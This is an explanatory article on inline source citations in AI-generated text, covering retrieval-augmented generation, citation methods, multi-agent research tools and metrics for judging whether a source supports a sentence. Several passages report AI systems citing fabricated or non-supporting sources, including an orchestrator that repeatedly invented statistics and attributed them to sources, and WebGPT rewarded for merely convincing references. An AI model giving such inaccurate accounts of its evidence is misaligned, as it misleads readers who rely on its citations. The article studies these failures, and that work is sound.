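# Inline source citations in AI-generated text: what they help a reader check and what they cannot guarantee

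## What an inline citation is and what it seems to promise

An inline citation in AI-generated text is a mark, usually a number, a link or a small icon, that ties a sentence to a source. Chatbots with web search, AI search engines and automated research tools place such marks in their answers so that a reader can find out where a statement comes from. Suppose that someone asks one of these systems about the lighthouse at Carrow Point, an invented place, and gets this reply:

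> The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871.¹ It changed from oil to electric light in 1934.² The tower is 42 metres high.³

All three are claim sentences, meaning generated sentences that state at least one fact a reader could check. The raised numbers are citation marks, which lead to the sources: a county history website, a page by a society of lighthouse enthusiasts and a tourist leaflet. The county history website should contain a line about the opening in 1871. That line is the cited passage, and the reader may have to search for it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on systems that generate text with evidence. The unit of citation was the whole document in 43% of the papers, the paragraph in 40% and the single sentence in 12%. The most common style, at 62%, was to place marks directly after the claim.

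### Where the words and the sources come from

A large language model writes by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and training stores what it learns as numbers called parameters. A model that answers "from memory" uses only these parameters. Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, explain why such an answer comes with no record of its sources. Training, unlike a search engine, keeps no index that leads back to the original pages, and a single generated sentence usually owes something to many training texts. A model could therefore correctly write "1871" with no record of which page the date came from.

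Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents to point to. The system first fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, then has the model write its answer with those documents in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and trained a search component, the retriever, together with a text generator. For a question x, a retrieved passage z and an answer y, one version of their system computes

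p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few passages that the retriever ranks highest. The term p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes this answer when it has both the question and that passage in front of it.

The generator still has its parameters, so it can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues saw this in their results. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the right answer. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, the retrieved passage influenced the start of the title but hardly affected the rest, which the generator could complete unaided. Retrieval also doesn't produce citations by itself. As Schreieder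 and colleagues point out, developers have to add a mechanism that refers the reader back to the retrieved documents.

A deep research agent searches many times and writes a long report with citations. According to Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, the agent usually breaks a broad request into smaller tasks, collects material with searches and other tools, and combines it into a text, which a second model may then review. The tool in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) spends 5 to 30 minutes on a request and draws on hundreds of online sources. A report of that size changes the reader's job. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main effort shifts from reading to working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

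### Four questions about one mark

A reader who sees the mark after "opened in 1871" will probably assume that the county history website is real, that it gives the date, that the system got the date there, and that the lighthouse did open in that year. These are separate assumptions, and some can be true while others are false for the same mark.

If the model made up the address of the county history website, the cited page does not exist. The assumptions that the page supports the sentence and that the model used it are then false too. The date may still be right, because the model may have learned it in training.

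A source supports a sentence if, read in context, it states or entails that sentence; researchers have formal measures for this. Suppose the lighthouse society's page mentions only that electric light arrived "in the 1930s", and the model supplied the year 1934 from memory. The page is real, the model drew on it, and the year is correct, but the page only partially supports the sentence. A reader who opens it can confirm the decade but not the exact year, which is the detail most worth checking.

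It is harder for a reader to tell whether the model used the source it cites. The county history website may exist and give the correct date, 1871, even though the model wrote the date from memory and then attached a page that matched. The answer would look the same either way. Researchers call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the sentence and influenced the model in producing it. There is reason to doubt that citations generally meet this standard. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of the internal workings of one small open model, found that the model's decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

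A cited sentence can be false even when the source exists, the model took the claim from it, and the sentence matches it exactly. If the tourist leaflet misprints the tower's height as 42 metres instead of 24, a sentence that repeats the leaflet's figure will match its source and still be wrong.

Audits of working systems find that a citation can have one fault without having others. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search. They collected 761,495 citations whose pages they could retrieve and evaluate. A language model, checked against human annotators, scored each citation. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence misrepresented its page. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 5.1%,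 the page's purpose conflicted with the user's needs, as when a factual question led to promotional material. If these faults were unrelated, about 0.42% of citations should have all three, and 0.42% did. The categories do not exactly match the four questions, since an unsuitable source may still be correct, and the audit did not examine whether the models had used the pages. Still, the results show that checking for one fault can reveal little about the others. About a fifth of all citations had an unsuitable source and no other fault, so comparing the sentence with the page would not have revealed the problem in any of them.

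### Traceable and verified

A claim is traceable if a reader can find the source the answer cites for it. It is verified once someone has opened that source and found that it supports the claim. If the links in the Carrow Point answer work, every claim in it is traceable, including the wrong height, even if nobody ever follows a link.

*Traceable Scholarship* (2026), an essay on generative AI in the humanities, requires more of a citation than a working link. The citation must lead from the claim to a specific location in the original source, so that other people can find the passage, compare the claim with it and propose a different reading. An AI-generated sentence that begins "according to Kant" and names no page fails this standard because readers can't scrutinise it and so can't refute it. On this view, a citation is valuable because it lets readers challenge a claim, not because it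 settles whether the claim is right. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) makes a similar distinction for records of how a text was produced, such as saved prompts and drafts: "Traceability should not be confused with truthfulness." Even a bad text can have a complete record of how it was made.

Companies have been less careful to distinguish citing a claim from verifying it. In its deep research announcement, OpenAI credited the tool's ability to "cite each claim" with producing "a well-documented, verified answer". In the same announcement, it warned that the tool can sometimes hallucinate facts, or state things without any basis, and may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. Citing each claim lets readers trace it to a source, but in most cases they still have to verify it themselves.

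### From training aid to standard feature

The first prominent systems of this kind cited sources largely to help the people who trained them. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (*WebGPT*, 2021) wanted to reward a model for accurate answers, so human raters had to recognise accuracy. Raters find this very hard when a claim is technical or vague. They can judge much more easily, and with less disagreement, whether given sources support the claim.

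WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, used a text-only web browser to search, follow links, scroll and quote. Each time it quoted a page, the extract was saved with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task, and used around 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers to train a second model to score quality. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. But the researchers called references "far from a panacea". Their procedure rewarded the model for choosing references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represented the evidence.

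A few months later DeepMind presented GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had it pair each claim with an exact quotation, so that a rater or user would not have to search a whole web page. "Verified" here means only that the quoted words appear in the source document, which the software guaranteed by constraining the model's output so that quotations matched it word for word. Human raters judged whether the quotations supported the claims. They rated 80% of answers both plausible and supported on a set of factual questions, and 67% on questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

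GopherCite had the retrieved text in its input, but it wrote the claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim. When they tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Many web pages repeat the slogan and perhaps none deny it, so a system that must always quote something is more likely to give the false answer.

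Search products soon took up the idea. In February 2023 Microsoft (2023) introduced a new version of its Bing search engine and said it "cites all its sources". Huang and Chang named Bing and the AI search service Perplexity as early steps that year, and noted that the citations in such systems were often inaccurate. ChatGPT followed in October 2024, when OpenAI announced links to sources and a sidebar listing them in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). By July 2025 the practice was widespread. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine chat systems from American, European and Chinese companies and found references inside the text in all of them, averaging from about two per answer for DeepSeek to ten for Claude.

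A conventional search engine lists links and leaves the reader to find the answer on the websites. A chat system writes the answer and selects the references meant to support it, so a reader who never leaves the chat depends on the system for both the answer and the choice of sources.

### The case for citing

A citation lets a reader check a claim without having to trust the model. If a sentence says the Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871 and cites the county history website, a reader who doubts the date can look for it there without knowing how language models work or how often they make mistakes. Without the citation, the reader would have to accept the sentence or search from scratch, and would not know when to stop looking. Even a failed check is useful, because a cited page that doesn't mention the date is a good reason to distrust the sentence.

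Citations also give credit. Huang and Chang argue that when a model doesn't name its sources, the people who produced valuable information go unacknowledged, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for harmful information. A citation on a prejudiced statement at least shows that the statement comes from a particular author and is not the model's own conclusion. Publishers also have an interest in being credited. When ChatGPT search appeared, the president of Vox Media, an OpenAI publishing partner, welcomed the prospect of better attribution and a wider audience for its journalism.

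However, inline citations credit only some of the people whose work contributes to an answer. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) distinguishes three functions of scholarly citation: letting readers verify claims, crediting contributors and tracing where information came from. He observes that research on citation by language models has dealt almost entirely with verification, and with text documents rather than datasets. A citation in a chat answer typically names a page that the system fetched for that question. The writers and data curators whose work went into the model's training usually get no mention. Methods exist for estimating which training data shaped a given output, but they take a lot of computation, give approximate results and do not produce anything a scholar would recognise as a citation.

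## How a system decides where to cite and which source to name

After a chat system fetches pages for a question, it has to decide which sentences of its answer need a citation and which page each citation should name. In some systems the model writes the citations along with the text, while others generate the text first and find sources for it afterward. Software can also link each citation to an exact passage in a document. Citing is harder in deep research agents because several models pass notes to one another, and each citation has to be preserved at every handover.

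### Writing the marks along with the text

The system labels each fetched passage and adds it to the model's input. For the Carrow Point question, the county history website might be labeled "block1" and the lighthouse society's page "block2". The model is instructed to put the label of the supporting passage after each claim. It then writes "The lighthouse opened in 1871" followed by a short code containing "block1", and the software turns the code into a small number or a link.

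OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, written for developers who build on its models, describes labels that can stand for a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. Line ranges show a reader exactly where to look but are harder for models to get right, so the guide recommends blocks for most systems. It also advises developers to stay close to the code format that OpenAI used in training, because unfamiliar formats cause more citation errors, especially on hard tasks or when the model can do little reasoning.

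This method needs only one pass, but as *C²-Cite* (2026) points out, it relies on the model following the format precisely. The model generates the label along with the rest of the answer, so it can write the wrong one or make one up. OpenAI's sample instructions forbid inventing labels, but the model may not follow them. Some failures are obvious. In *Unexpected citations from native web search calls*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 complained that fragments of raw citation code kept appearing mid-sentence. A wrong label does more harm because the resulting citation looks like any other.

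### Writing first and finding sources afterwards

Post hoc citation takes a finished text and adds citation marks or corrects it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes an early system, RARR, which searched for evidence for any text generator's output and edited unsupported statements while keeping as much of the original as possible. RARR needed no access to the model's parameters, so developers could use it with models they could not inspect. Other methods trace sources from internal signals the model computes while writing. Commercial products also add citations after the answer is written. Under the "accurate" setting described in Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the model finishes its response before linking segments of it to documents.

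The search for a matching source is the weak point. Search components usually turn texts into lists of numbers and rank passages by how close their numbers are to the claim's. Rasheed and colleagues explain why closeness is a poor measure of support. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" brings up papers that mention both, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else. A page reporting that Carrow Point's lighthouse missed its planned opening in 1871 would rank high as a source for the claim that it opened that year. A separate check of the claim against the page, like the one in RARR, can catch some of these errors, but the model will still have written the sentence from memory and not from the page.

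*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterward on four sets of tasks, using one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for nearly all the methods. Each task came with reference citations that a good answer should contain. "Coverage" is the share of these that appeared in the answer, not the share of sentences with a citation. "Correctness" combines the share of the system's citations that were right with the share of reference citations that it found. The fairest comparison is between the two plain retrieval methods, which differ less in other respects than the more elaborate ones.

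| Task set | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 34% | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 58% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80% | 81% | 28% | 27% |
| FEVER (checking single claims) | 70% | 75% | 77% | 67% |

Citing afterwards found more of the expected sources than citing while writing on every dataset, though the gap was negligible on scientific papers. Its citations were less often correct on long documents and single claims. Among the more elaborate methods, the trade-off was sharpest on FEVER, where a model that reasoned step by step and cited as it wrote reached 94% correctness with 27% coverage. The best method that cited afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. Saxena and colleagues recommend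 citing afterwards for high-stakes work and citing while writing where precision matters most, as in strict claim checking.

Some of the paper's numbers are hard to interpret. It defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet the step-by-step method on FEVER has a recall of 88% and a coverage of 27%. It also calls retrieval the main driver of citation quality, both for citing while writing and for citing afterwards, but on ALCE the answer-first method scored 88% for correctness without a retrieval step and 34% with one. Both orders also did badly. Human evaluators found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection in 37% of cases for citing afterwards and 41% for citing while writing. Much stronger models are now in use, so the direction of the differences is more informative than the scores themselves.

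### Tying each mark to an exact passage

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced a citation feature in 2025 for developers who build software with its models. The developer supplies documents, and the feature splits them into sentences before passing them to the model with the question. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the model writes its answer with citations in a fixed internal format, and the software reads these, copies out the passages they refer to and returns each one with its location. The location is a range of characters in a plain text file or a range of pages in a PDF. If the county history website's text begins "The lighthouse opened in 1871.", the citation would contain that sentence and its start and end positions.

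An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The software copies the passage, so the model can't misquote it. Anthropic's guide adds that the citations feature will not cite documents or locations the developer did not supply. This rules out fabricated references as long as the supplied documents are genuine.

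A valid pointer does not guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. If the model wrote "The lighthouse opened in 1817" and cited the sentence that gives the year as 1871, the pointer would still be valid. The feature also does not ensure that a claim gets a citation. According to the documentation, developers who extract facts from a document should check that each one has a value and at least one citation, because the software guarantees neither. Scanned pages without extractable text, titles, and background notes that a developer attaches to a document can't be cited.

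Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested three ways of getting such exact citations. Their framework, FullCite, requires a document label and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. The simplest strategy just asks the model for them. The constrained strategy controls the model's output word by word: after a claim it permits only a document label, and inside a quotation it permits only words that continue a passage in a supplied document. The post hoc strategy lets the model write freely and then repairs quotations that are slightly off, replacing each with the most similar passage in the document that the model named. It measures similarity as

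J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of words in the two passages. The researchers set the threshold at 0.7.

Suppose the model quotes the county history website as saying "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1817", but the year on the page is 1871. The two versions contain nine different words in total and share seven of them, a similarity of 0.78, so the software would replace the faulty quotation with the real one. The quotation would then be accurate, but the claim before it would still give the year as 1817. A reader who compared the two would notice the conflict, which is a good reason to display the quotation.

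Yeginbergen and colleagues tested the strategies on two small open models and three sets of questions, scoring from 0 to 100 how far the quoted passages overlapped with reference evidence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 13 when simply asked for quotations, 55 with constraints and 62 with repair. Both enforced strategies scored higher than simple asking in five of the six pairings of model and question set. The exception was Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, where the score fell from 29 to 21 under either strategy. The models were generally better at naming the right document than at finding the right passage in it.

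The system required valid citations, and if the model failed to produce one after three retries, it replied that it could not answer from the documents. This happened around 40% of the time on ASQA. The order of the documents also affected which ones were cited. Each biomedical question came with five relevant documents, but 82% of the citations went to the first two. So even a valid citation may name the source that came first in the input rather than the one that best supports the claim.

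### Citations lost between agents

In a typical deep research agent, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researcher and orchestrator therefore work from text that another agent has already shortened or reworded. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for tracing a citation error to the agent where it arose, and applies it to three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

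They judged each agent only against the material it had received. A language model looked for passages in that material that supported a given sentence, then compared the citations on those passages with the citations on the sentence. This yields four kinds of error:

- The agent's input does not support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
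- The sentence has citations, but they leave out a source that it needs.

The method explains a fault in the final report by starting with the agent that wrote it and working backwards until it finds an error. The researchers used 20 research questions and sampled about 200 sentences for most agents. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the automatic verdict matched the human label 76% of the time.

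One AI-Q report stated that Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price. The researcher's note had cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator reworded the sentence and dropped the citation. In another case, figures on how long central banks hold their reserve investments came from one World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited a different one. Some MS-Agent reports cited the internal numbers of an agent's notes, which are useless to a reader.

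The cited sources fully supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the faults to the orchestrator, and about 70% of those were citation errors rather than hallucinations. The researcher erred more often, on 71% of its sampled sentences compared with 31% for the orchestrator, but many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The method also searches backward and stops at the first error it finds, so when two agents have introduced errors into the same sentence, it attributes the fault to the later one.

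TrajectoryKit failed differently, with hallucinations making up 95% of its faults. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every stage, while the other two systems use stronger models for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they did not test this by swapping models.

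Because agents that condensed one document at a time made few errors, the researchers tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator raw extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher agent's notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Adding an instruction not to use information without a citation brought it to 69.6%. Neither change reduced the quality of the reports. The standard errors were between three and four percentage points, so gains of about five points are promising but not firmly established.

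Citations can also disappear when a single model uses a program to condense its search results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that the program may return the correct records but the final message may still leave out a citation. It advises developers to have the model call its tools directly when the answer must keep its citations.

### Whether every sentence needs a mark

Some sentences are poorly suited to a citation, although a rule requiring one for every sentence would be simple to enforce. "A lighthouse warns ships of danger" is common knowledge, so a citation would only add clutter. "Carrow Point was slow to modernise" might be the model's own conclusion from the dates. A citation after it would wrongly suggest that the conclusion appears on the cited page, so it would be more honest to present the sentence as an inference and cite the sources for the dates.

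Sentences that combine sources need more care. "The lamp burned oil for 63 years" follows from the opening in 1871 and the change to electric light in 1934, but neither page contains the number 63, so the reader needs both citations and the subtraction. Hirsch and colleagues found a case in which a researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The agent cited a press release that gave the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents it did not cite.

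When a sentence has no citation, a reader can't tell whether the system judged one unnecessary or failed to provide one. In the FullCite experiments, answers to yes/no questions had the lowest citation rates under every strategy. The models often opened with an uncited "yes" or "no", which was the whole answer, and gave their first citation a sentence or two later.

OpenAI's published guidance favors selective citation. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers to define which claims need support. The guide's sample instructions for drafting call for citations on concrete claims about matters such as products, customers, figures and dates. Where there is little to cite, the model should use placeholders or "clearly labeled assumptions". The guide also tells the model not to search again just to cite nonessential details. OpenAI's formatting guide tells the model to cite every source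 that materially supports a statement and, when sources disagree, to cite the conflicting ones and describe the disagreement. The formatting guide's templates differ on where to put citations. One puts them at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, which leaves the reader to work out which sentences they cover. Others put them after each supported sentence.

When Anthropic announced its citation feature, it promised citations for "any claims derived from the source material", which would exclude common knowledge. All this guidance is for developers, and the companies' own chat products may follow other rules. Anthropic publishes a system prompt, the standing text that tells Claude how to behave. When the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published version, Claude listed guidelines for web search and citation among several unpublished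 additions. The evidence for them is Claude's own account.

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which sentences they most wanted to see cited. They sorted 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged into eight categories: missing information, copied errors, doubtful claims, vagueness, bias, medical content, jargon and unclear writing. They paired sentences from different categories, and 402 participants chose which sentence in each pair should get the citation. Removing pairs with broken text left 2,596. People preferred citations on medical sentences over those in every other category, and this preference was strongest when the other sentence was vague, at 76%.

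Eleven language models then faced the same choices. The best, from DeepSeek, matched the human choice 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed" in 58.7% of their comparisons, while Llama 70B chose them in 74.8%. Ando and Harada attribute this to the many such tags in the models' training data. For sentences containing numbers, the human rate was 61.9% and Mistral Small's was 48.0%. For sentences naming a person, the human rate was 51.7% and Llama 70B's was 41.3%. Claude and GPT-5 came within a percentage point of the human rate on numbers, and Claude also did on names.

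The researchers also trained five models on part of the human choices. Agreement improved by up to 11.8% relative to the untrained model, though two of the five got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would agree, or how much better than 63% a model could do. The participants also had to choose one sentence from every pair, so their choices show which kinds of sentence they would cite first, but not how many sentences in an answer they would want cited.

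## How researchers measure whether a source supports a sentence

Judging whether a cited source supports a sentence is usually easy for a simple claim such as "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871." It is harder when the source gives only part of the information, or when the reader has to infer the claim from two facts in the source. Researchers needed a definition of support that settles these cases before they could count supported sentences.

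### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed the definition of support that much later work builds on. A sentence s is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source. The test does not check whether the sentence is true, so a sentence that repeats a tower's misprinted height from a tourist leaflet passes.

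A reader can't apply the test to "It changed from oil to electric light in 1934" without knowing what "it" is. The full definition therefore replaces each sentence with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning and makes sense alone. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it answers "he was 25 years old". The paraphrase names Harrison and the album, *Wonderwall Music*. A Wikipedia passage supports the paraphrase by giving his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), but it never gives his age, so the definition allows simple arithmetic. Support is harder to judge when it depends on background knowledge. The running times of three films add up to 558 minutes, but they support a claim about the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for a reader who knows that those films make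 up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators work in two stages. The annotators first read the text without its source and decided whether they understood it, because people who can see the source tend to forgive unclear writing. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information. The text failed if a detail was slightly altered or context was missing. Five people judged each example, and any two agreed on the support verdict 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. The annotators agreed less often with two experts from the research team, who were stricter about ambiguous wording. For example, the annotators accepted a document about "mayer" as support for a statement about John Mayer, but the experts did not.

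The scores were higher, as they should be, when a question-answering model had the source document in its input. About 87% of its understandable answers passed with the document, compared with 22% to 25% without it. But a high score doesn't mean the writing is good. Summaries that a program assembled from a news article's own sentences passed 99% of the time, compared with 54% for the summaries published with the articles.

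### From verdicts to scores

An answer usually has several sentences and several citation marks, so researchers combine the verdicts into a few percentages. The simplest is citation coverage, which ignores support altogether:

coverage = claim sentences with at least one mark / all claim sentences

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two further measures, citation recall and citation precision:

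recall = claim sentences that their cited sources fully support / all claim sentences

precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Recall is measured on all the sources cited for a sentence taken together. In the formula for precision, N is the number of marks, and T_fs is the number whose source fully supports the sentence by itself. T_ps is the number whose source partially supports the sentence, counted only when the cited sources together support the whole sentence and none does so alone. Without this rule, a system would lose points for combining information from two pages.

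Suppose that an answer about Carrow Point has five claim sentences and six marks:

| Claim sentence | Cited sources and what they contain | Fully supported? | Marks that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871. | County history: opened in 1871 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The tower is 42 metres high. | Tourist leaflet: 42 metres | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The lamp burned oil for 63 years. | County history: oil lamp from 1871; lighthouse society: electric light from 1934 | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
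| The first keeper, Thomas Hale, served for 20 years. | County history: Hale was the first keeper; lighthouse society: nothing about him | No | 0 of 2 |
| Ships can see the light from 18 miles away. | None | No | None to count |

Four of the five sentences have a citation, so coverage is 80%. Three of the five are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. Recall can never exceed coverage, because a sentence needs a citation to be fully supported by one.

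Recall and precision detect opposite faults. A system that cited every page it had found after every sentence would have high recall, but most of its citations would be useless, so its precision would be low. Liu and colleagues also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 63%.

Uncited sentences lower recall under this definition. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) allows for a second version that leaves them out, on the grounds that users of a search product see only the sources it cites. Excluding uncited sentences would raise recall in the Carrow Point answer from 60% to 75%.

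### The first audit of AI search engines

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to answers collected in February and March 2023 from four search products that cite sources: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The 1,450 queries included past Google searches, new questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", how-to queries, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. One of 34 annotators judged each answer, except for 250 answers that three annotators each judged so that the researchers could measure agreement. Agreement was above 82% for every type of verdict. The researchers expected a citation for almost every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic".

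| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The best-known result is the average recall of 51.5%, but YouChat, which rarely cited anything, lowered it considerably. The other three engines average 65%. *Generative Search Engines* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, misreported the figure as showing that half of the engines' responses lacked supportive citations. The audit had counted sentences, not responses, and many sentences that failed may have had partial support.

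Annotators tended to find engines with more precise citations less useful (a correlation of −0.96, though with only four engines). Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this, since a sentence copied from a source is almost always supported by it but may not answer the question. Bing Chat, which stayed closest to the wording of its sources, copied statements about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63% on Google queries with a short factual answer and 44% on the All Souls essay questions, which no single web page is likely to answer.

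### Handing the verdict to a machine

An annotator took about four minutes to check each answer with citations, at a cost of a dollar. That is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test every new version of a system. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the procedure in a benchmark called ALCE, which has 3,000 questions and sources cut into 100-word passages. The benchmark uses an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The classifier, written φ(premise, sentence), returns 1 if the sentence follows from the premise and 0 otherwise.

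A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ returns 1 for all its cited passages joined together. For precision, the program looks for irrelevant citations. A citation c is irrelevant to a sentence s if both of these hold:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1

The program treats a citation as irrelevant, with a precision of 0, if the cited passage does not support the sentence on its own and the sentence is just as well supported without it. Every other citation on a fully supported sentence has a precision of 1, and all citations on an unsupported sentence have a precision of 0. For the Carrow Point answer, this method gives the same result as the human rules. The results would differ if the county history gave both the 1871 and the 1934 dates. The program would then treat the society's page as irrelevant, whereas ALCE's human raters gave credit to any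 citation that partially supported a fully supported sentence.

The classifier agreed with human judges 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision, and it ranked the tested systems in the same order. It was less reliable once a system used it to choose answers. On one question set, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the system kept the one with the highest recall score from the classifier. This raised the classifier's recall score from 75% to 84%, but recall as judged by people rose only from 75% to 79%. About half of the apparent improvement came from answers that the classifier rated higher than people did.

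Newer evaluations mostly use a model judge, a general language model that is given the sentence, the source and written instructions. A judge can explain its verdict and give finer grades than yes or no, but it may be related to the system it is evaluating. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate on answers from Microsoft's Bing, but cautioned that Bing itself ran on GPT-4.

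### How far to trust the judges

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven sets of human verdicts to test automatic judges. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached only about 80% on macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on supported and unsupported claims. The researchers also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training. In over 66% of them, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had only an extract.

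Recent model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which had models back medical claims with word-for-word quotations, a judge matched two annotators on 89% and 91% of 70 claims, and the annotators matched each other on 91%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found 80% to 95% agreement with people for three judges. Borderline claims are harder to settle in the second study's task, where GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, judging them overstated or otherwise unsupported.

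Scores are lower on harder material. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a long report and gave 624 pairs of claims and citations to eight models acting as judges. The judges' F1 scores for recognising factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to establish that any judge was better than the others. Some of the cheapest models did as well as expensive ones. Even among judges with similar scores, some accepted too many bad citations and others rejected too many good ones.

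The human verdicts used as the standard contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took examples from 14 existing test sets and first had a model discard statements that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They removed about 42% of the examples for this and similar problems. Further filtering left 1,749 examples, and the researchers inspected those where models had plausibly disagreed with the official verdict. They found that 6.7% of the 1,749 had the wrong verdict and 9.1% were ambiguous. Some depended on knowledge that a reader may lack, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, and others on how precise a statement must be, such as whether "1000" is a fair report of 1000.3. Correcting the errors and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, from second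 place to fifth among nine judges.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges' verdicts with GPT-4o's on 45 sets of answers submitted to a research competition, and found that they differed mainly on partially supported sentences. Another person who reassessed the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

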